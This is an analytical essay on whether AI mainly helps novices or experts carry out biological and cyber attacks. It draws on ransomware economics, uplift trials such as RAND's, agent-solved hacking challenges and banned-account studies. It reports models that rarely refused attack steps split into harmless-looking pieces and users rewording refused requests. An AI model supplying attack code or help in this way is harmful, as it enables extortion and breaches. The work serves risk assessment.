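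Hong and colleagues give a similar explanation for why trained researchers have worked successfully with AI while the participants in their own study struggled. AI agents may widen this gap. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that agents let a wider range of people use specialised biological design software, but also let experts test and refine far more designs than before.

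Novices can be a greater danger than experts because there are far more of them. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a vast scale if they could. A country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology doctorates would then have 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 with a doctorate. If a novice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and an expert has a 1 in 20 chance, the expected number of successes is 0.003 from novices and 0.01 from experts, so experts are the greater danger. If AI raises a novice's chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected number from novices rises to 0.03, making them the greater danger even though nearly all of them would still fail.

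These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out some things that favour the critics. It assumes that experts work alone, whereas Aum had several trained scientists in one organisation, and it leaves out that experts may already have a laboratory. On the other hand, it counts only people with doctorates as experts, which excludes laboratory technicians, biology graduates and scientists from neighbouring fields. These people are much more numerous than virologists and much closer to success than a philosophy student.

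The most worrying group may be this middle one, experts in adjacent fields, who *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. A chemist who needs to know some virology has less to learn than a novice, but she is still limited by expertise, whereas a ransomware crew is limited by capacity. So the critics are probably right that the untrained beginner is too narrow a target, but their argument doesn't show that biological attackers are mainly short of time or staff.

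### What AI gives experts

The best recent evidence on experts comes from system cards, developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists test how much the model could help with a biological or chemical attack, from the first idea to release. They rated it on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

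These ratings are experts' own estimates of the time they saved, which is weaker evidence than timing them with and without the model. Another part of the same evaluation supports the idea that AI multiplies what people can already do. Anthropic asked people with biology doctorates to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical flaws, while more specialised experts consistently produced plans that were largely feasible.

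Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already give expert teams "significant help" in a literal sense, because they raise general productivity. In biology, it didn't count this gain as crossing its threshold for novel weapons, which it meant for a much bigger change, such as constant access to a world-leading expert.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model still fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats rare expert talent as the limit on developing novel weapons.

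The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had already objected to that kind of reasoning in *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of an earlier card. He accepts that the lack of a Nobel-calibre virologist is one barrier, but thinks many other barriers add up to a layered defence, and that a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists. If he's right, a model that slightly lowered several barriers could add a lot of risk without replacing a great scientist.

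Experts also face limits in the laboratory. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with lab work. GovAI notes that automating laboratory work may become possible, which would weaken this limit for experts and perhaps for beginners.

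### Trials with newer models

No one appears to have published results from a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, comes closest. It describes a small trial in which novices used either a pre-release version of Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Graders scored the plans against a list of 14 things a successful plan would need, and found that Beam gave less help than Kimi K3. Because the trial only compared written plans made with two AI models, it can't show how much either model helps beyond what the internet provides, or whether any of the plans would work. Reflection also wrote that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, and Anthropic said in April that it was supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory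 skill.

Even a trial that found a large benefit from AI would leave much of the path to an attack untested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the 2025 trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The increase in risk may be smaller partly because an attacker would still need the materials, a way to release the pathogen and the desire to attack.

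## What limits a skilled cyber attacker

Someone who wants to extort money from companies can rent most of what they need. In ransomware-as-a-service, one group writes the software that encrypts victims' files and runs the website where victims negotiate. Other criminals, known as affiliates, use the software to attack companies and hand over a share of the ransom. An affiliate who can't break into a company can buy access from a broker, so nobody needs all the skills an attack requires. Nothing comparable seems to exist for people who want to grow a dangerous virus, so they have to find nearly everything they need for themselves.

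### Where the skill comes from

In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, then one of the largest ransomware groups. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than 168,000 of the messages and describes a group with managers, a payroll, software developers, system administrators and a recruitment process. Some recruits didn't know they were working for criminals, which suggests that part of the work required only ordinary programming skill.

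LockBit, another large ransomware group, suffered a similar leak when someone hacked its management system in 2025. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found 75 user accounts, 62 labelled "newbie" and only five "verified". "Newbie" may mean new to LockBit rather than new to hacking, so the label is weak evidence that beginners could do the work. But the group was clearly looking for newcomers, since it ran a low-tier programme to scout for affiliates.

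Experts' tools also reach people who couldn't have made them. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian market for attack technology and had access to the full range of services on sale there. WannaCry, a 2017 attack that investigators attributed to North Korea, relied on an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until someone leaked it. Anyone who copies an exploit gets most of the benefit of the skill that went into it, whereas someone who steals a vial of virus still has to keep it alive and grow more.

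Attackers often don't need the best tools, because many attacks succeed when someone has left a known flaw unfixed or trusted a fraudulent message. Murphy and Stone, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

Some governments maintain hacking teams that regularly attack the largest technology companies. These teams can work on a single target for months without having to make a profit. An AI model that taught them basic hacking would not help them, but one that let each team watch ten targets instead of one might help a lot.

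### Hours inside the network

Skilled cyber attackers are more common than people who can make a pathogen, but they are still scarce. Murphy and Stone argue that there are far fewer of them than there are vulnerable companies, partly because people with the same skills can get well-paid software jobs. They conclude that a shortage of trained people, not of targets, has limited the number of attacks.

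Much of the work comes after the break-in. The attacker has to learn how an unfamiliar network fits together, gain wider permissions, find the data that matters and avoid setting off alarms. Networks differ, so a script that works in one company may fail in the next, and the attacker has to notice and adapt.

The groups' spending is consistent with this. Gray and colleagues traced $31.2 million of Conti's expenses through Bitcoin payments, at least $21.9 million (70%) of which went to salaries. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites an estimate that a ransomware group needs at least $100,000 a month to operate, and puts hardware and software at only a few thousand dollars of that. The paper questions how useful the $100,000 estimate is, because it's unclear what kind of group it describes.

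The division of ransoms also suggests that skilled operators are scarcer than software. Gray and colleagues found 17 Conti ransom payments that the recipients had immediately split in two. In nine of them, the core group kept 20% and the affiliate, who usually did the breaking in, got 80%. If software were the main shortage, the core group that supplied it could probably demand more. But affiliates also bear costs and risks, and ransomware groups compete for them, so the split doesn't prove that operators are the main shortage.

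### Choosing whom to attack

An attacker with more targets than time has to choose among them. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains the economics in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. An attacker who wants money must gain more per attempt, on average, than an attempt costs, counting the attempts that fail. The cost includes finding the victim, getting in and collecting the money.

Herley divides attacks by how their costs grow. Let C(N) be the cost of attacking N people. An attack is scalable if C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N). Sending scam emails is scalable because emailing twice as many people adds little cost. An attack is non-scalable if its cost rises in proportion to N, as it does whenever someone has to spend time on each victim.

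Scalable attacks reach millions of people, but they are conspicuous, so defenders learn to block them and rivals copy them. Non-scalable attacks avoid this problem, but Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that they must target people of higher than average value, which works only if that value is visible and a few people hold most of it.

Profitable targets are hard to identify. Suppose one target in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. Herley shows that the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). For comparison, he notes that a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. An attacker can use a stricter test but will then miss most of the profitable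 targets.

This suggests that AI could increase the number of attacks without teaching anyone to hack. If AI made each attempt ten times cheaper, an attacker could afford one success in 200, and the sign would need to be only 50 times as common. Many people and small firms that attackers now ignore would become worth attacking.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, similarly explain why most internet users escape harm despite poor security. An attacker may occasionally get into someone's bank account by knowing their dog's name, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. That calculation assumed that people would do the searching, and a language model that could read a million social media profiles might change it. However, bank accounts have also become harder to get into with a guessed password since 2011.

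Ransomware crews can choose targets more easily because companies publish information about their size and business. If one company in 100 would be profitable to attack and one attempt in 20 has to succeed, a sign that a company is profitable needs to be only about five times as common among profitable companies as among the rest. The crew is then limited mainly by the hours it has to attack the companies it has picked.

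### Turning access into money

Herley thinks people underestimate how hard it is to make money from a successful break-in. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices. Herley therefore argues that the difficulty of recruiting mules, rather than of stealing passwords, limits this kind of theft. He cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its operators only $2.7 million.

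Ransomware solved part of this problem, since victims pay in cryptocurrency and no bank can reverse the payment. Herley expected it to work best against people without good backups. Later crews got around backups by stealing the data before encrypting it and threatening to publish it.

Many victims don't pay. Castaño and colleagues found 208 negotiation chats in the LockBit records, and in many of them the victim never wrote anything. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, but its victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. It's unclear whether the attackers mainly wanted money, so they may not have considered this a failure.

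The economics of profit explain criminals much better than state teams, which usually want access or damage rather than money.

### Getting caught

Attackers also hold back because they might go to prison. Investigators can often identify them from reused software, working hours or habits, and police can arrest them when they travel. Murphy and Stone add that governments such as Russia's sometimes pressure local criminals whose attacks cause diplomatic trouble.

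In 2024, police from 12 countries seized LockBit's servers, and its revenue fell by almost 80% that year. The group survived, and Castaño and colleagues infer from usernames that at least seven of its earlier affiliates returned. Law enforcement can apparently reduce a group's revenue without removing the skilled people who work for it.

AI could weaken this constraint. Murphy and Stone expect that software which writes new exploits and works around the clock will leave fewer of the traces that investigators rely on. A crew that needs fewer people also has fewer who might betray it. But an attacker who uses a commercial AI model leaves its developer a record of his requests, which the developer can pass to the police.

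### How Google DeepMind looked for the costly steps

Rodriguez and colleagues tried to work out which of these costs AI would reduce first. They treat the danger from AI as a fall in the price of attacks, and compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of goods that represents what people buy, and the researchers do the same with a representative set of cyberattacks.

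The researchers first selected seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, exploiting previously unknown flaws, and two kinds of attack on websites. They drew on records of real breaches and on a Google catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, made by groups connected with over 20 countries.

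The 12,000 attempts came from known hacking groups using Google's Gemini model. They are good evidence of how experienced attackers use AI, but they can't show what a beginner would do with it. They also leave out anyone who used another company's model instead or ran one on their own computer.

In the second step, the researchers looked for bottlenecks in each type of attack. They examined breach records and asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. The experts estimated how many days each stage would take a typical Google security expert without AI, and what equipment it would need. The researchers priced the days at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

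| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (stealing or damaging things) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

A few very large attacks affect these averages a lot. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, the average share for actions on objectives falls from about 18% to 11%. The attackers hid their code in a software update, which gave them a way into thousands of organisations, so they probably needed a great deal of labour to exploit the ones they cared about.

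The table may be a poor guide to ordinary crime. The researchers chose these 13 attacks because they were exceptionally damaging, and the costs are for doing each one once, from scratch. A ransomware affiliate rents tools whose cost is spread over many victims, so he spends little time preparing them, but he has to spend time studying each new company and working through its network.

For the third step, the researchers propose tests of how much AI reduces the effort needed to overcome each bottleneck. These would measure how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and whether it can repeat the task on many targets. The fourth step combines the results into a score for the overall reduction in effort.

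The measure of expertise would capture capability uplift, and the measures of time and repetition would capture throughput uplift. A single score for overall effort would not separate the two, because making a stage easier can both let beginners in and let experts do more.

The published test of Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't measure most of what limits a skilled attacker. It gave the model up to 30 commands per challenge and recorded whether it succeeded, but it didn't time anyone. Success rates can't show how many more targets a skilled person could attack with AI, so the researchers judged that AI mainly added speed and scale from the model's weakness at hard tasks and from how attackers were already using AI.

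### What a capability score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a model's performance on hacking tests is, by itself, weak evidence of how much risk it poses. A risk assessment also has to estimate how often attackers would use the model's hacking ability and how much damage they would do with it.

Attackers may be more likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them work on many victims at once, is easy to use without much expertise, or helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers. Cheaper attacks and parallel work matter most to a crew limited by capacity, while ease of use matters most to a novice, so a developer who considers only the novice will miss about half of the reasons attackers adopt a tool.

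Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot during an intrusion, phrased without any sign of bad intent. The three models they tested, released in 2023 and 2024, answered at least 90% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% of them right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk moderate, because answering questions one at a time wouldn't let attackers handle many more victims, and a beginner wouldn't know what to ask.

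That judgement now describes the past, as they expected it would. They wrote that ransomware work after the break-in might be relatively easy to automate, and that automating it would save a lot of labour. They also cited a 2024 METR estimate that AI could do some tasks for about a thirtieth of what a person would cost. Agents that run parts of an intrusion would lower the cost of attacks and increase their scale, even if they were no easier for a beginner to use.

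Phishing shows why a test has to measure what limits the attacker. Herley has argued that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails because only the most gullible people reply, and the scammer has limited time for conversations. A test of how convincingly a model writes emails would miss that limit. If AI could also conduct the conversations, the scammer would have less reason to put off sceptical people.

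### Where expertise still limits attackers

Lack of skill limits cyber attackers much more when the target is well defended. A company that fixes known flaws quickly and watches its network closely may be safe from nearly everyone who can't find a new flaw, and few people can find one. Murphy and Stone cite research by the think tank RAND, which found that turning a flaw into a working exploit takes about three weeks on average and that people who do this work stay at the forefront for only about three years. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months.

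For these targets, the shortage is more like the one in biology, where attackers lack expertise. A crew with plenty of time but no one who can find new flaws will keep failing, and a model that finds them would let it break into organisations it couldn't before. In one sense that would be novice uplift, since the model supplies expertise the crew lacks, but its members may have spent ten years breaking into easier networks.

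AI of this kind also changes which targets are worth attacking. lucavauda's blog post *Failure got cheap* summarises a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues in which the value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. In an invented example, that cost is $50,000 and each victim yields $500, so the attacker needs 100 victims to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, two are enough. Obscure programs with few users, which have often been safe only because nobody bothered with them, then become worth attacking.

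Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, found that criminals were already using AI widely to deceive people, but found only a few public reports of attackers using it to exploit software flaws. Most AI-assisted attacks on software were still taking place in research settings. The survey predates the much more capable models of 2026, so it is better evidence of which use came first than of how attackers use AI now.

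### How quickly attackers learn from failure

An intruder whose code fails usually finds out within seconds, often with an error message that helps her identify the reason. She can change a line and try again a few minutes later. If she has a copy of the target software, she can test on her own computer, where no one will notice. A biologist whose cells die may have waited a week to find out, and she may not be able to determine whether the cause was the temperature, contamination or a mistake on the first day.

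As a rough illustration, an intruder who can test a change every ten minutes gets 48 results in an eight-hour day. A biologist whose experiments each take five days gets 73 results in a year if she runs them one at a time, and the intruder would pass that number on her second day. The biologist can run several experiments at once, but she still has to wait five days for a result before she can use it to design the next one.

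Fast feedback makes hacking easier to learn without a teacher, which is another reason why there are so many hackers. It also helps AI agents, which can run a command, read the error and correct themselves without a person's help, whereas in biology they usually have to wait for someone to do the experiment. Murphy and Stone add that developers can train models on cyber tasks more easily, because the tasks run entirely on a computer and developers can have the model practise as often as they like.

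Retrying has limits against a real target. A trick that fails once will usually fail again against the same defences, so the attacker needs a new one, and each failed attempt may alert the defenders. She can't always rehearse either. If she wants to disable a power station, she may have no copy of its equipment and may get only one chance before the operators shut her out. Her position is then closer to the biologist's, and state teams that take on such targets can spend months preparing.

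Quick feedback is also a reason to worry about novices in cyber. A beginner can try a model's first suggestion, see it fail, paste in the error message and ask again. A model that is right only one time in five may therefore be enough for her to complete many simple cyber tasks, though it may be nearly useless to her in a laboratory, where each mistake can set her back by days.

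## Who gains more from AI in cyber tasks

Beginners can learn from an AI model even if it is often wrong, and skilled intruders can give it the work that takes up most of their time. Measuring which group gains more requires giving AI to both, but researchers have mostly tested beginners. The best trial so far provides weak evidence that beginners gain more, contrary to the argument that skilled intruders should gain more because their working hours are scarce.

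### The RAND trial

The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned a trial from RAND to measure how much AI helps attackers who are less skilled than expert researchers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks. Half, chosen at random, could use leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI.

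The attacks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player proves she has broken into a practice system by finding text hidden inside it. They covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND arranged them into three complete attack chains and gave people eight hours.

AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole chain. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so only the easiest one was much use for comparing who benefited. On that chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues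 describe the evidence that novices gained more as limited.

If novices made up half of the participants, about 39 of them would have had AI and 39 would not. With groups that small and completion rates near 50%, the margin of error on an 18-point gain is roughly 22 points either way. The margin on the 13-point gap between the gains of novices and technical participants is larger, roughly 31 points, so a trial of this size could easily produce such a gap by chance.

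In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so refusals seriously slowed about one in five people with AI. The laboratory trial in biology ran its models without safety classifiers, so the two trials measured somewhat different things. Refusals probably reduced the gains in the RAND trial, and they reduced novices' gains most if novices found it harder to reword a refused request.

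### Why beginners might gain more

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the novices' larger gain may be an example of skill-levelling, in which weaker performers catch up with stronger ones. Researchers have found this effect in other kinds of work. A model gives roughly the same advice to everyone, but someone who doesn't know how to scan a network learns how to do it, while someone who has done it for years only saves a few minutes of typing.

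In the trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step.

A ransomware crew doesn't need onboarding, and it spends most of its time working inside the network, after the steps where novices gained most. The onboarding result is therefore poor evidence of how much AI would help the crew.

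The gap in percentage points may also make novices' advantage look larger than it was, because people who already know a lot may have little room to improve on an easy chain. For example, if AI raised novices' completion rate from 20% to 38% and technical participants' from 85% to 90% (invented figures), novices would gain more points, but AI would prevent a third of the technical participants' failures and less than a quarter of the novices'.

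### What the trial couldn't measure

The technical participants were more skilled than the novices, but almost none of them completed the harder chains even with AI, so they are a poor substitute for people who break into companies for a living.

The trial also measured whether a person could complete a fixed set of tasks, which is a poor way to measure capacity uplift. Suppose an intrusion takes a skilled operator ten hours. With an agent it takes seven, and only two of those need her attention. In a trial that timed one intrusion, she would be 1.4 times as fast, but with ten hours of attention she could now run five intrusions instead of one. RAND's participants worked on one set of challenges and had no reason to run several attacks at once.

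RAND's closest measure of capacity is speed, but its speed figures cover only people who completed a challenge. AI probably helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, and their times would make the AI group look slower. The real speedup may therefore be larger than measured, particularly for novices, because AI seems to have added more finishers in that group.

The practice systems had no staff watching for intruders, and nobody had to choose a victim or collect a ransom. A novice who is easy to detect might do well in a practice system but get caught at once in a real company. A crew might get most of its time savings from work that the challenges left out, such as reading stolen files.

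Aguirre and colleagues advise AI developers to avoid enabling new attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. That is reasonable advice to draw from a trial of people below expert level, but such a trial gives developers no reason to think that experts gain less from AI.

### How quickly the trial dated

The models in the trial were chatbots from 2025, and a novice had to understand their suggestions well enough to carry them out. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

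Some of these challenges had been too hard for nearly everyone in the trial, including technical participants with AI and eight hours. On this kind of task, novices now appear able to do what people with some training couldn't do a year earlier. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. Script kiddies used to need someone more skilled to write their tools, but Claude Code can now write them on request.

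This result has limitations. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, so it wasn't a trial of real novices, though their prompts needed little skill. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target system. The systems were also vulnerable and undefended, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

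The result weakens the case that AI mainly helps people who are already skilled, since the agent needed very little expert judgement on these challenges. But it doesn't show that novices now gain more than crews. An agent that can do a whole challenge for a few dollars would also let a crew attack many more targets at once, and the crew would know better than a novice what to do when a real company's defences blocked an attack.

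### Beginners and code written by AI

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight attack tasks that a low-skilled, opportunistic attacker might realistically try, and had experts check that each step was feasible. The tasks covered five tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. The team then tested ten models from four families, asking for one harmless-looking step at a time.

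The models rarely refused, even when they recognised the safety concerns in a separate test. Most produced functionally complete code, and the code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was closest to ready for use.

In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, either with help from AI-written code or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

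When Che and colleagues instead analysed the results task by task, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. They estimated that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform a randomly chosen person without it about 59% of the time (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference. They attributed the uncertainty to having only eight tasks.

Weaker participants seem to have gained most here too. Among people who did tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this apparent skill-levelling could be luck. People who score badly once often do better the next time without help, because bad luck contributed to the first score. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, the weakest would have appeared to improve anyway.

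The study also did some of the attacker's work in advance by dividing attacks into steps, which experts had checked. Finding steps that are feasible and each look innocent takes knowledge of how attacks work. A skilled attacker already has that knowledge, but a beginner who has to work out the steps herself might get less from AI, or might ask for the whole attack at once and get a refusal. That could partly explain why refusals were so common in the RAND trial and so rare in this study.

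### The little evidence on professionals

The only study that clearly gave the same AI model to both professional hackers and beginners, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), is now very old. It recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B model.

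With AI, the beginners completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

Everyone used AI in the second hour, so practice from the first hour could have made the model look more helpful than it was. Some volunteers were also short of time in the second hour, which would have made it look less helpful. The model was weak by today's standards, which may be why the experts gained little from it.

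Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers a much larger comparison, from NeuroGrid, an online contest the company ran in November 2025. In the contest, 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams didn't use AI. They had three days to solve up to 36 challenges. Hack The Box found that better teams gained less in the number of challenges they solved and more in speed.

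| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed of AI teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

This is the pattern one would expect if AI makes beginners more skilled and experts faster. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. AI didn't let the top teams solve anything that humans couldn't solve without it, but it did let them finish much sooner. The contest also had a fixed number of challenges, so a fast team eventually ran out, whereas a ransomware crew that finished early would move on to another company.

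The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have been better or more motivated to begin with. If the top 5% was taken separately within each group, it contained only six AI teams. Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, including in AI skills, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need both experts and AI.

Published accounts also differ on ordinary teams. According to Hack The Box, AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower on average. Both could be right if a few AI teams were extremely slow, since those teams would raise the average time but hardly affect the medians Hack The Box used. In its press release, Hack The Box also says that lower-performing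 AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. In all of these accounts, the best teams gained the most speed.

In the RAND trial, by contrast, novices had the larger speedup. One likely reason is that NeuroGrid's teams directed agents, which takes skill, while RAND's participants mostly got advice from chatbots. RAND's technical participants were also far from elite, and its speed figures were too uncertain to rank the groups with confidence.

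How much this matters depends on how much faster AI would make a real crew. In the earlier example, 1,000 crews succeed 3,000 times a year. If they became 1.4 times as fast, like RAND's technical participants, and spent all the saved time on more attacks, they would add 1,200 successes. The 10,000 novices would match that if one in 40 of their attempts succeeded. If the crews became 4.1 times as fast, like NeuroGrid's top teams, they would add 9,300 successes, and the novices would need almost one in five attempts to succeed.

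*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on finding flaws in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional penetration tester, who is hired to attack an organisation's own systems. At those prices, attackers could get more than three times as many hours of work for the same money. But the study didn't test the same people with and without AI, so it can't show how much more a skilled person gets done with an agent.

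### The trial that nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned professional penetration testers to work with or without AI. Such a trial would provide the most direct evidence on capacity uplift.

Such a trial could give each tester many separate, defended practice networks and a fixed number of working hours, and let them attack as many networks at once as they liked. The main result would be the number of networks each tester broke into. Researchers could also record how much of the time each tester spent working rather than waiting for an agent. Since experts differ a lot in ability, the comparison would be more precise if each tester worked for one period with AI and one without it, in random order.

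Wages don't seem to be the main obstacle. At the university study's rate of $60 an hour, 100 testers working 40 hours each would cost $240,000. Building realistic networks with active defenders would probably cost more, and testers good enough to resemble the best criminal crews may be hard to recruit. The results would also become outdated quickly, as RAND's did.

### Asking experts to estimate the gain

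Without such a trial, researchers have to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI and other organisations, covers attackers at five levels, from amateurs to the best-resourced state teams. The largest estimated increase in harm from AI at the time came from amateurs who send phishing emails, but the paper found no other clear link between the increase in harm and an attacker's skill.

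The nine scenarios differed in type of attack and victim as well as in the attackers' skill. The amateurs were phishing, the mid-level groups were running ransomware and the state teams were spying, so a difference between them could come from the type of attack or the victim. In two scenarios with equally skilled ransomware groups, AI increased the expected harm when the groups attacked small companies and slightly reduced it when they attacked large ones. Apparently the choice of victim can matter as much as the attacker's skill.

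The expected harm from state espionage also fell with AI, which is hard to believe. The paper gives two explanations. The language models that simulated the experts predicted that the AI tools of the time would hinder a highly skilled team. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the average by cutting off the more extreme possibilities. This second effect is an artefact of the method, so the fall is not good evidence that elite attackers gain nothing from AI.

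Human experts estimated only one scenario. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for it, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. One expert gave a figure a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

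In the scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. A method whose results depend this much on the choice of estimator can't reliably detect a modest difference between skilled and unskilled attackers.

All the experts also had to base their estimates on two tests of whether a model can solve hacking problems or find and exploit flaws in real software. Neither measures how many victims one person can handle. The paper calculates "volume uplift" by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, so a thousand new beginners and a crew that works much faster can produce the same figure.

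## What banned accounts and investigated attacks show

Records of real attacks include professional attackers, whom trials with volunteers leave out. AI developers keep logs of what their users asked for, and security firms sometimes recover the tools and messages that attackers leave behind. These records show how attackers use models, but they don't measure uplift directly, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

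### A year of banned accounts

The largest of the published collections is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts too, but the researchers picked these because they knew enough about each one to match its activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations of particular techniques.

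They then scored every account from 0 to 100, adding up points for how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the person did or might have done. If they had multiplied the points instead, a zero on any one measure would have made the whole score zero. They wanted the score to flag cases like someone with no bad intent who accidentally got an agent to write a self-spreading program. They describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction that an attack will succeed, so a score of 60 doesn't mean twice the expected harm of a score of 30.

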